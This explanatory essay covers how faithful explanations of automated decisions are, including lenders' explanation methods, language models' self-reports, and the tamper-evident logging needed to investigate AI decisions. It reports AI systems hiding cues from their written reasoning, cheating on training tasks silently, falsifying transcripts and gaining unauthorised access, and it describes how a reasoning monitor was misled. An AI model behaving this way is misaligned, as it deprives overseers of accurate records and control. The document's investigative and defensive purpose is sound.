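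Researchers found a suitable defence for 88 per cent of a racist classifier's decisions. That figure covers all 1,235 people in the test group, including those rated low-risk, so it is not the rate among people the classifier treated badly. For 68 per cent of the group, they found defences of both possible ratings, so an operator could have justified either one. They found each defence by trying many combinations of characteristics and keeping one that passed a statistical test. A defendant with the public records could verify the test result, but that result is a fact about other defendants and does not show how the classifier works.

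Pooling the cases was of limited help. Zhou and Joachims measured how often people who fitted a defence had received the same decision. With defences of up to three characteristics, the average was 62 per cent for the racist classifier and 67 per cent for one that predicted reoffending perfectly. An auditor who saw only one of these figures would have no obvious threshold to compare it with. When Zhou and Joachims allowed defences to include race, the racist classifier's figure rose to 92 per cent, while the perfect one's barely changed. But an auditor who has the defendants' details and the decisions can make that comparison without any explanation from the operator. Outsiders can also use such data to estimate the decision rule itself, as a later section describes.

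### Honest ambiguity

A lender with nothing to hide might send the applicant the same letter. In the tree example, she would have got the loan with either an income of 50,000 or a north-bank address. A program that looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision has to rank a raise of 26,000 against a house move, and the model provides no basis for ranking them. "Income too low" could mean that she would have got the loan with an income of 50,000, which is true, or that the lender refuses everyone below 50,000, which was the false claim in the bouncer story.

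In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that the freedom to choose among explanations is harmless when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model, but becomes a problem when the party choosing the explanation expects the recipient to use it in a complaint. They ran four explanation methods on the same prediction for the same person. SHAP, which compares a person with a reference group and divides the difference in output among the features, gave a large share to the first feature on the list, while DiCE ranked the ninth feature highest. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 different sets of changes for each individual that would have reversed the decision.

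Swapping one model for a similar one can also change the explanation. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases. The explanations differed even for a person for whom both models made the same prediction.

The lender can also change which reason comes first, without making any error in its sums, by choosing the group it compares the applicant with. American credit rules allow some of this freedom, as the first section mentioned. In the original scoring model, a north-bank postcode is worth 53 points more than hers. Suppose four in five applicants live on her side of the river and the average applicant gets 17 more points than she does for income. Compared with that average, she loses 17 points on income and about 11 on postcode, so income comes first. Compared with people who only just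 passed, nine in ten of whom live on the north bank, she loses about 48 points on postcode, which almost certainly comes first.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. That seems right about rankings and percentages, but it doesn't make all explanations equally good. If a model never receives the applicant's age, an explanation that cites her age is wrong. If doubling her income still leaves her below the pass mark, a letter telling her that a modest raise would have been enough is also wrong. An examiner with access to the model could refute either explanation. But the examiner could not prove dishonesty from the lender's choice between two defensible explanations. That would take other evidence, such as emails showing that the lender tried several methods and kept the one that left out postcodes.

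### Whether the real reason matters

In legal scholarship, Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object to explanation methods even when operators use them in good faith. Many of these methods fit a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates the real one, and then report how the surrogate works. LIME, one of the best known, creates artificial applicants similar to the real applicant, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design", but add that they don't mean the software has intentions.

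In one illustration, an imaginary law school selects students with a neural network that uses only test scores and college grades. A straight-line surrogate matches the network well for average applicants but is badly wrong for those far from the average. An applicant with a very high test score would conclude from it that a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network required 3.4. The explanation method LIME would avoid this error by fitting a separate line for her, but two rejected students can then receive different formulas, each of which would have admitted the other.

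Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, has argued that people mostly need a justification. Babic and Cohen report her view that a bank may offer any legitimate reason that fits the data, such as a low credit score, even if that reason did not cause the model's decision. Mathilde Cohen, another legal scholar, has made a related argument about human officials, who in her view rarely have to disclose their actual motives.

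Babic and Cohen reply with the example of a man whose date rejects him because she "won't date men under six feet." He later sees her with someone who is five foot eight. He would not be satisfied to hear that height, though not her actual reason, is a perfectly acceptable one. They also argue that giving a merely acceptable reason can do practical harm. In another example, a court clerk notices that everyone who got parole that morning had a high school equivalency diploma, and tells an unsuccessful prisoner that he failed because he didn't have one. The prisoner might spend the next year earning a diploma that makes no difference to his parole.

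Hadfield's position is reasonable on whether a decision was justified, but reconstruction has to establish what produced the decision, and a merely acceptable reason does not show that. Such a reason would also fail to satisfy the American rule on credit refusals, which requires the real factors. Babic and Cohen propose using models simple enough to read and accepting that these will sometimes be less accurate. That would help the applicant only if she could also be sure that the model she was reading was the one used to refuse her.

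### When the examiner runs the method

Most of these objections weaken if an examiner can run an explanation method on the real model. The examiner then chooses the cases and the settings, and the lender can't substitute a pruned tree. Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner with this access to ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly. Some of those tests might resemble explanation methods, but the examiner would design and run them.

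LIME would work quite well on the real tree. If its artificial applicants have incomes between 22,000 and 28,000, income never changes the outcome and the postcode always does, so LIME gives the postcode all the weight. If the range extends well beyond 50,000, income gets some weight too. A lender could use the wider range to draw attention away from the postcode. An examiner would run LIME with both ranges and learn that the postcode decides the outcome for people on her income, while a much higher salary would outweigh it.

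A lender can still cheat, because explanation methods often test a model on combinations of features that no real person has. The lender can change how its model handles those inputs without affecting any customer. Researchers have used this to make biased models look unbiased. An examiner can reduce the risk by using realistic applicants, perhaps real ones with a single feature changed.

### Proving that an explanation came from the model

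Lenders often refuse to hand over a model because it is commercially valuable. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, offer a way round this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic technique that lets one party prove it has done a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers that went into it. Their system produces a LIME explanation together with a proof that it came from a particular hidden model:

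1. Before it takes any applications, the lender publishes a commitment to the model's weights. It also publishes or commits to the LIME settings, such as how wide a neighbourhood to use.
2. The applicant sends her details with a random number. The lender combines this with a secret random number that it committed to earlier and uses the result to generate the artificial applicants, so neither side can pick convenient ones.
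3. The lender runs the model on her details and on the artificial applicants, fits the weighted sum, and sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof.
4. Her computer checks the proof against the published commitment.

This defeats the bouncer's trick, which depends on a new substitute for each applicant. A lender that had committed to the real tree could not produce a valid proof for an explanation based on the pruned tree. The applicant also doesn't need anyone else's letter, so the query bounds no longer limit her.

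Making and checking a proof is fairly quick for small models. With 300 artificial applicants, the lender's server took at most about a minute and a half to make a proof, and checking it took about an eighth of a second. Ordinary LIME works less well when an applicant is far from the borderline, because the model may refuse all her artificial neighbours too, leaving no difference in outcome to explain. Yadav and colleagues therefore built a variant that first looks for a nearby point with the opposite outcome, which raised the time for a proof to nearly five minutes. However, their neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and their forests had five or six trees. A language model's account of its own decision is a different problem, covered in the next section.

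A valid proof shows only that the lender followed the procedure it had committed to. It doesn't show that LIME is a good method or that the lender's settings are sensible, and the lender may have picked that procedure because it tends to play down postcodes. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could also train a model from the start to make biased decisions and yield innocuous explanations, by penalising it during training whenever its explanation shows something awkward. Ruling that out would take a further proof about how the lender trained the model.

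The applicant would also have to know that the proof concerned her actual case. Some of the data about her may come from a credit bureau, and if the lender entered somebody else's debts, the proof would be valid but would not apply to her. The proof also doesn't cover anything that happens after the model produces its output, so it would not show that a clerk had overridden an approval or that a faulty program had put the wrong reason in the letter.

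## How far language models' reports about their own decisions can be trusted

A lender that uses a language model to decide applications can ask the model to explain its decisions. An explanation can be wrong even if nobody at the lender swaps in a pruned model or picks a convenient reference group, so a lender that passes it on unchanged and in good faith may still mislead the applicant.

### What happens when someone asks a model why

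Suppose the model refuses an application on Monday, and on Thursday a complaints officer asks, "Why did you refuse this?" The software feeds Monday's transcript and the new question into the model, which writes a likely continuation. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that this is just another run of the model. The software has no stored account of how the model reached Monday's answer.

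Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and got the reply that it was real and could be found in the main legal databases. The lawyer had only made what auditors call an inquiry, but treated the reply as a confirmation.

Sarkar's conclusion that models cannot explain themselves seems too strong. He assumes that a later run has no access to information about the earlier computation. But nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which produce each new word using intermediate numbers computed for every earlier word in the transcript. If the same version of the model rereads the same text, those numbers include the ones that led to Monday's refusal. So the information may be available, but ordinary training does little to make the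 model use it. A model can produce an equally convincing answer from general knowledge about why lenders refuse people.

Even this link can fail, because by Thursday the lender may have updated the model or its software may have dropped the chain of thought from the transcript. When random sampling determines whether the model refuses or approves, the file contains no explanation for Monday's result, yet the model will give a reason for either outcome.

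People can also misreport the reasons for their decisions. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

### Planting a cue

Researchers usually test explanations by creating a cause that they already know about. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue added, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the answer moves to A, the cue probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The result is a mention rate:

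mention rate = changed answers whose explanation mentions the cue ÷ all answers that the cue changed.

If the cue changes 200 answers out of 1,000, and 50 of the 200 explanations mention it, the rate is 25 per cent. Some answers would have changed anyway because of sampling, so careful researchers estimate how many and correct for them.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions. Across 13 reasoning tasks, such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. In their explanations, the models defended the wrong answers on their merits. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer and found only one that mentioned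 the bias.

Those models wrote out their reasoning only when a prompt told them to. By 2025 developers were training models to reason at length before answering, and Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on these models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Brevity did not cause the omissions, since the chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that included it.

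Another Anthropic team, led by Jack Lindsey, compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with the computation they traced inside the model. One group of internal components estimated the rough size of the total, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That explanation correctly justifies the answer, but it does not describe how the model found it. The model had probably learned the explanation from human writing and the method it actually used from practice at predicting numbers.

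The same team found that written steps sometimes do match the computation. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, it carried out the step it wrote down. When a user asked for a cosine that was too hard for it to calculate and suggested an answer, it worked backwards from the suggestion but wrote the steps as if it had worked forwards, so both chains of thought looked like ordinary arithmetic.

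### Pressure on written reasoning

Developers can lower mention rates by training on the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised signs of shortcuts in the model's reasoning. A shortcut is a way of satisfying an automatic grader without doing the task properly.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that, over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while solutions with the marks of a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

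If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only the suspicious words would have seen a big improvement.

Google now avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. That precaution may not be enough, because training can also influence the reasoning indirectly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which open models learned to cheat on their training tasks. Some runs included a *KL penalty*, which penalizes a model for producing text that its original version would have been unlikely to produce. In those runs the models still cheated, but their reasoning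 described honest attempts to solve the problem. This is plausibly because the original model would rarely have written about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such sentences.

Models may also write down less of their reasoning. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. An investigator would at least notice missing reasoning more easily than misleading reasoning.

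### Asking what the model would have decided otherwise

A refused applicant often wants to know whether she would have got the loan if the lender had not known something about her. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, put that kind of question to GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, both fairly old models. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, including loans and promotions, and varied the person's race and gender to make 520 prompts. They also ran each decision with race and gender removed, so they could compare the model's estimate with its actual decision.

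The researchers measured differences in *logits*, here the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". Including race and gender moved GPT-4.1's answer by 3.85 logits on average, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of approval to 98 per cent. When asked what it would have decided without that information, GPT-4.1 gave estimates that were 9.24 logits away from its actual answers without it. For Qwen, the two figures were 1.34 and 5.46. For both models, assuming that race and gender had made no difference would have been more accurate than using the model's own estimates.

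Part of the error may come from the wording of the request, which made a "yes" more likely overall. An investigator would face the same problem, because any request has to be worded somehow. Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. Asked for the same estimate, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35 per cent of the time, and it never explicitly mentioned the person's race or gender in the question it sent. An answer based on the copy's reply is much better evidence, because it comes from an experiment. An investigator with access to the model can run that experiment directly.

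### Explanations that follow behaviour

Some self-reports do much better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families to classify a text, then edit it as little as possible so that their own classification would change. The researchers fed the edited text back in to check whether the classification changed. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and judged whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other.

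Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success, and each doubling in size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the success rate. But turning a glowing review into a hostile one would change almost any competent model's classification, so a model may succeed because it understands reviews, without any special knowledge of itself.

The prompt also mattered. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits were smaller and overlapped more with passages that human readers had marked as important. A reviewer who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred these, but they were worse because the edits were less likely to change the classification.

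In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained language models to give explanations that match their behaviour. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B and used three kinds of cases: exam questions with a hint, stories of personal conflict framed in the first or third person, and requests from users with a stated role. For each case, they removed the cue, such as the hint, ran the model again and recorded whether its answer changed. They then trained the model to predict whether the answer would change. An extra term in the training objective kept the model's ordinary answers close to those of the original model.

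Training still changed some of the answers, which let Guo and colleagues test whether the model had only memorised its training data. Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B either way. The model learned from its training data that removing the hint changes its answer, but that is no longer true. If it had only memorised that data, its explanation would match the old behaviour. In conflicts like this, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for exam questions, 82 per cent for stories and 63 per cent for requests.

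The effect disappeared when Guo and colleagues removed the KL penalty that kept the answers steady. That penalty acted on the decisions, while separate examples taught the explanations. The experiments with cheating models also used a KL penalty, but it probably covered the reasoning text as well, which could be why it did harm.

Guo and colleagues also looked for a causal link inside the model. They copied internal values from one run into another, one position at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the steadying term. In another experiment, they taught a model new answers to nonsense questions without teaching it how to explain them. It correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint 90.5 per cent of the time.

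The labels did not have to be perfect. In tests on the exam questions, the effect appeared once about 70 per cent of the explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour. Explanations from a Llama model also worked, although they initially agreed with Qwen's on only 53 per cent of examples. Accuracy, however, fell from 88 per cent to 69 per cent.

These results are strong, but they answer a narrow question. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, and the question always named the cue. An investigator who asks "Would the answer change without the postcode?" must already suspect the postcode. If the investigator doesn't and asks only "Why did you refuse her?", the model has to mention the postcode unprompted. To address this harder case, Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, taught models to mention cues such as a Stanford professor's supposed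 opinion, then put them through training that rewarded following the cue. The models still learned to follow it but almost always mentioned it, whereas models that had not been taught to mention cues usually did not.

Developers could also make a model's reports accurate by changing its behaviour to match them. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models to be consistent across related answers, including their descriptions of themselves. They note that this training can change either the description or the behaviour to make the two match. Changing the behaviour might make a better lending model, but it would not help an applicant refused under the old version. If that version used postcodes but reported that it didn't, training could make the report true by stopping the model from using them, but the evidence of what happened to the applicant would be lost.

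### A test that does not read the explanation

A model's report that it weighs income heavily might be based on what most lenders do, and be correct only by luck. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) therefore separates accuracy from *grounding*. A report is accurate if it matches what the model does, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes.

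The researchers needed preferences that a model could not guess. They invented 100 pairings of a character with a type of product, such as Gregor Samsa with washing machines, and gave each pairing random weights on five attributes, such as price and noise. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products as each character would, without showing it the weights. In a separate session, they asked it to state the weights it had used.

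Partway through training, the model chose well but described its choices badly. Its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights but only about 0.25 with its stated weights. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its choices. So a model can make decisions competently for a long time before its account of them becomes accurate. The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters never learned to describe their choices accurately. Their stated weights ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues do not know why.

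They then built 32 pairs of models, training both models in each pair on the same data for one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one gave accurate reports. For each model, they estimated how much every added component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical. This comparison did not use the content of the reports. Models that reported accurately averaged 0.34 and those that did not averaged 0.08, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36.

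Scores varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.26 among the accurate models and 0.10 among the inaccurate ones. If the scores followed bell curves, a cut-off of 0.28 would pass about 2 per cent of the inaccurate models but fail about 40 per cent of the accurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues therefore treat a high score as good evidence and a low score as weak evidence. They also suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be right for the wrong reasons. The test requires white-box access, and so far it covers only simple preferences added to a model by light training.

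### Privileged access

A model has *privileged access* to a fact about itself if it can report that fact more accurately than an outsider who has studied its behaviour. Without privileged access, an investigator can learn nothing from the model's answer that they couldn't learn by studying its behaviour.

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers and another to predict the same answers from examples. The model predicting itself did better. Siyuan Song and colleagues objected in 2025 after testing models' judgements about language. Song's team found, according to a summary by Atkinson and colleagues, that similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage. A fair test therefore needs to compare the model with another that closely resembles it and has plenty of examples of its behaviour.

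Guo and colleagues count their results as evidence for privileged access because their models described themselves better than they described the source of their training explanations. One of their comparisons is less convincing because the outside model, which could explain the trained model's behaviour on the nonsense questions only at chance level, had never trained on the nonsense data.

The Atkinson experiment rules out common sense as the source of the reports, because the weights were random. It doesn't show that an outsider would do worse. Atkinson and colleagues worked out each model's real weights by fitting a simple statistical model to 16 of its choices. An investigator who can submit 16 applications may have little need for the model's self-reports. Self-reports would be most valuable where decisions are rare or nobody can repeat them, but they are also hardest to check in those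 cases.

### Using a self-report that has passed a test

A test gives the investigator an error rate, which most testimony lacks. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the postcode changed the applicant's result. Tests on similar applications show how often the model mentions the postcode when it did change the result. Suppose they also show that the model wrongly blames the postcode in 5 per cent of other cases. The investigator's new estimate depends on the mention rate:

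| Mention rate in tests | If the explanation mentions the postcode | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 68 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 87 per cent | 8 per cent |

If a model mentions a deciding factor only 25 per cent of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, its silence about an applicant's postcode is almost useless as evidence. It lowers the estimated chance that the postcode decided her case only from 30 per cent to 25. A mention is still useful. At a mention rate of 80 per cent, silence is informative too, but there would still be about a one in twelve chance that the postcode decided her case.

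These figures apply only to conditions like those of the test. A model that reliably mentions hints in exam questions may not mention postcodes in loan files, and a model that answers accurately when asked about a named factor may do worse when asked an open question. Some developers also test whether a model can shape its own chain of thought. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on one such benchmark than any current model, so its not mentioning a factor might be weaker evidence that the factor played no part.

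The investigator can reasonably use a tested self-report to choose which factor to examine first, then change that factor and rerun the model. Investigators also questioned models after incidents in 2026, as a later section describes. To apply a test result to a past decision, an investigator needs the version of the model that made the decision. If the lender has replaced that version and kept no copy, nobody can measure how reliable its explanations were.

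## What has to be recorded, and how a record is shown to be complete and unaltered

The version of the model that made the decision is only one of the things a later investigator needs.

To reconstruct the loan refusal, the investigator needs the exact numbers the model received after the lender's software fetched and converted them. The application form is not enough. If the software read a monthly income as an annual one, the form would look right but the score would be wrong, and without the model's input nobody could tell whether the refusal came from a data error or from strict scoring.

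The record must include the model version and its configuration, including the pass mark of 600 and the code that prepares the data. If a re-run gives 610 instead of the logged score and nobody recorded the version, the investigator can't tell whether the model changed or the log is false.

The record must include both the model's original score and the output sent to the applicant, in this case the letter. Both are needed to check whether the letter matched the score and whether the model or a later step refused the applicant. A note of any human intervention, including what the software had proposed beforehand, shows whether a clerk overrode an approval. Timestamps show which credit file was current and whether the clerk acted before or after seeing the score.

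Scoring models rarely use random numbers. If one does, the investigator also needs the *random seed*, the starting number from which software generates its random draws. Without the seed, a different score on a re-run could be due to chance.

### What an agent adds

An agent makes a long series of decisions, each of which depends on what it has read so far, so the list grows.

| Item | Question nobody can answer without it |
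|---|---|
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Did the operator tell the agent to behave this way? |
| The message or schedule that started the run | Did anyone ask for the action? |
| Retrieved documents and memory, as the text the model received | Did something the agent read mislead it? |
| Tool calls with their results | What did the agent do, and what had it learned by then? |
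| Tools and permissions available | Could it have done the job more safely? |
| Model version, sampling settings and random seed | Does a re-run differ by chance, or because the model changed? |
| Output as served | What did the user see before approving or objecting? |
| Approvals, edits and interruptions | Did a person authorise the action? |
| Timestamps and an identifier for each agent | In what order did things happen, and which agent did them? |

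The record should include the results of tool calls, which are easy to neglect. Suppose an agent runs a command that wrongly reports that a database is a test copy, and the agent then deletes the database. The deletion looks reckless on its own, but the command's output suggests that the fault lies in the command. The record should also include the text of any retrieved document, not just a link, because somebody may have edited the document since.

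OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined, keeps many of these items by default. They installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action, and compared consecutive copies to see which files had changed. They sort what they found into five "planes":

- **Reasoning and cognition:** the reasoning text in session transcripts, and any change of model during a session.
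- **Identity and configuration:** settings, permissions, credentials, and the files that define the agent's character and limits.
- **Knowledge and recall:** memory notes, a searchable index of those notes, and a profile of the user.
- **Communication:** messages, attachments, and the settings for channels such as Telegram.
- **Actions and effects:** tool calls paired with their results, scheduled jobs, and tasks handed to temporary subagents.

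The grouping is most useful as a checklist. Gruber and Hilgert applied it to an earlier forensic study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents, and found nothing under reasoning or actions. This was partly because AutoGen's developers had withdrawn its runtime logging, but also because the earlier investigators had not treated reasoning and structured action records as kinds of evidence to look for. Gruber and Hilgert have so far tried the grouping on only two systems besides OpenClaw, both from published descriptions.

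The biggest gap in OpenClaw's files is the assembled context, the full text that the model received at each step. The software sometimes keeps a list of the files it inserted, with their lengths, but the list may be missing or may describe only the latest state. An investigator can recover some earlier versions of a memory file from the agent's calls to read or edit it, but no call records a change the user made by hand.

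Some of the records OpenClaw keeps are easy to misread. When an agent starts a subagent, the agent's instructions appear in the subagent's transcript as user messages, so someone who read only that file might blame a person for the agent's request. Transcripts can also contain reasoning and tool details that the user never saw. The reasoning text is only what the model's provider returns, which for current Claude and Gemini models is a summary of the model's reasoning.

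### What disappears first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order of volatility for AI systems, modelled on RFC 3227, a guideline for collecting evidence from ordinary computers. It runs from the evidence that disappears soonest to the evidence that lasts longest:

1. Memory on the AI chips, including the intermediate numbers the model computes. New requests overwrite it, and with current tools recovery is mostly an aspiration.
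2. The assembled context, which usually vanishes with the request unless the serving software logs it.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit, which investigators can have only if someone was already capturing them.
4. The working memory of the host computer and the agent software.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The store of documents that the system searches, which changes as people add and remove files.
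7. Saved traces of the agent's actions, and its memory.
8. Model weights.
9. Training data and the history of how the developer made the model.

Evidence near the top is seldom available to anyone who did not prepare for an incident. Evidence near the bottom lasts, but usually the model's developer holds it and the person harmed can't get it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this an inversion between volatility and reachability.

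The order is a sensible default, though software can depart from it. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs (layer 5) once they are more than 24 hours old, and may delete an entry in its register of subagent runs (layer 7) 60 minutes after creating it. The log clean-up also runs when the program starts, so an investigator who launches OpenClaw to inspect it could delete the logs they need. They should copy the disk before launching the program, and find out the software's deletion schedule.

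### Making alterations visible

Once the operator has recorded the right things, an investigator still needs some assurance that nobody has edited them. A *hash chain* provides part of it. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means "joined end to end" and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Each hash therefore depends on every entry before it.

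Suppose a log holds the scores 640, 571 and 612, in that order, and 571 belongs to a refused applicant. SHA-256 is too long to work by hand, so we use a simpler fingerprint here. Starting from 0, we multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the new score and keep the last three digits. Later, someone at the lender changes 571 to 517 to make the refusal look less marginal.

| Entry | Original score | Original fingerprint | Altered score | Recomputed fingerprint |
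|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 0 × 7 + 640 → 640 | 640 | 640 |
| 2 | 571 | 640 × 7 + 571 = 5,051 → 051 | 517 | 640 × 7 + 517 = 4,997 → 997 |
| 3 | 612 | 51 × 7 + 612 = 969 → 969 | 612 | 997 × 7 + 612 = 7,591 → 591 |

If the forger changes only the score, anyone who recomputes the fingerprint of entry 2 gets 997, but the log shows 051. If the forger corrects that fingerprint, the mismatch moves to entry 3. If they correct every fingerprint to the end, the log is consistent again, and only someone who kept the original last fingerprint, 969, can tell that the log has changed.

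In the toy version, the forger could bring the last value back to 969 by also changing the third score to 990 (997 × 7 + 990 = 7,969). Real hashes are designed to prevent this kind of compensating change, which is impractical with SHA-256.

Checking one old entry against the end of a chain requires working through every later entry. A *Merkle tree* makes the check faster. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. In a log of four entries, the lender can prove to the applicant that hers is the second by giving her the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. She hashes her own entry, combines it with those two in turn, hashing the result each time, and compares the final hash with the published root. For a log of a million entries she would need about 20 hashes, and she would learn nothing about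 the other applicants as long as the lender had added a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

A similar proof can show that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, with new entries added only at the end. But a lender could show one root to the applicant and a different one to a regulator, so the applicant and the regulator need a way to compare the roots they were shown.

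*Outside timestamping* stops the lender from rebuilding the whole log later. The lender sends its latest hash to an independent service, which adds the time and signs the result. This proves that the log existed in that form no later than the stamped time. If the lender copies the signed reply into the log as the next entry, every entry after it must have been added after that time. Entries between two stamps must therefore have been added between the two stamped times. With one stamp a day, the lender could still rewrite Tuesday's entries on Tuesday evening, before the next stamp. Hourly stamps would cut that window to an hour.

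These methods expose a deletion but can't recover the deleted entries. To protect entries from deletion, the operator needs *append-only storage*, which accepts new entries and prevents old ones from being changed or deleted for a fixed period. It protects the record better if another organisation administers it, since the operator's own administrator might be able to lift the restriction.

An agent may be able to edit the log of its own actions. OpenClaw, for example, keeps its transcripts in the user's home directory and its runtime logs in a temporary folder, and the agent can run commands on the same machine. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing the two, since a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript may be a sign of tampering. The comparison helps only if the logs survive and nobody has altered both records.

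A safer design puts the logger between the agent and its tools, on a machine where the agent has no account, and has the logger copy each call before passing it on. Outside investigators of a July 2026 incident at OpenAI found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

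### False entries and missing ones

An unaltered entry can still be false. A hash chain would have preserved Horizon's errors perfectly.

An unaltered log can still be incomplete. If the software numbers its entries, a later deletion leaves a gap in the numbering, but an application that never reached the logger leaves none. The only way to detect that omission is to compare the log with an independent count. If the credit bureau supplied the lender with 10,412 files in March and the log holds 10,398 decisions, someone has to account for the other 14. An agent's logger will likewise miss actions if the agent finds a way to act outside the system without going through it.

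A search of a complete archive can still miss relevant records. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. It had used AI agents to scan about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, but the scan missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while assembling material for outside investigators, and found a fourth incident among them, from January.

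The scan seems to have failed because it looked at the wrong transcripts, so reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have helped. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

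That is much better evidence than the first scan, but finding four known incidents is a fairly weak test of a search. A search that finds only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴), and one that finds 80 per cent would do so 41 per cent of the time. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the search, which may have made them easier to find than incidents it didn't know about.

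Checking a random sample of the transcripts that the first pass set aside would not rule out a large number of missed incidents. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found nothing, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained an incident, but in a set of 472 million, about 470,000 transcripts could still contain one. Planting realistic test cases and counting how many the search catches would be more informative.

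The reviewer's judgement is a separate source of error. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's chain of thought and found that they would have missed one of the incidents, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems under attack as simulated. Anthropic does not say that the reviewer in its wide search had this weakness, but an investigator would want to know how much that reviewer relied on the model's own account.

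### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the most prominent law that requires logs of this kind. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. *Article 12* of the Act requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after sale, and monitoring it in use.

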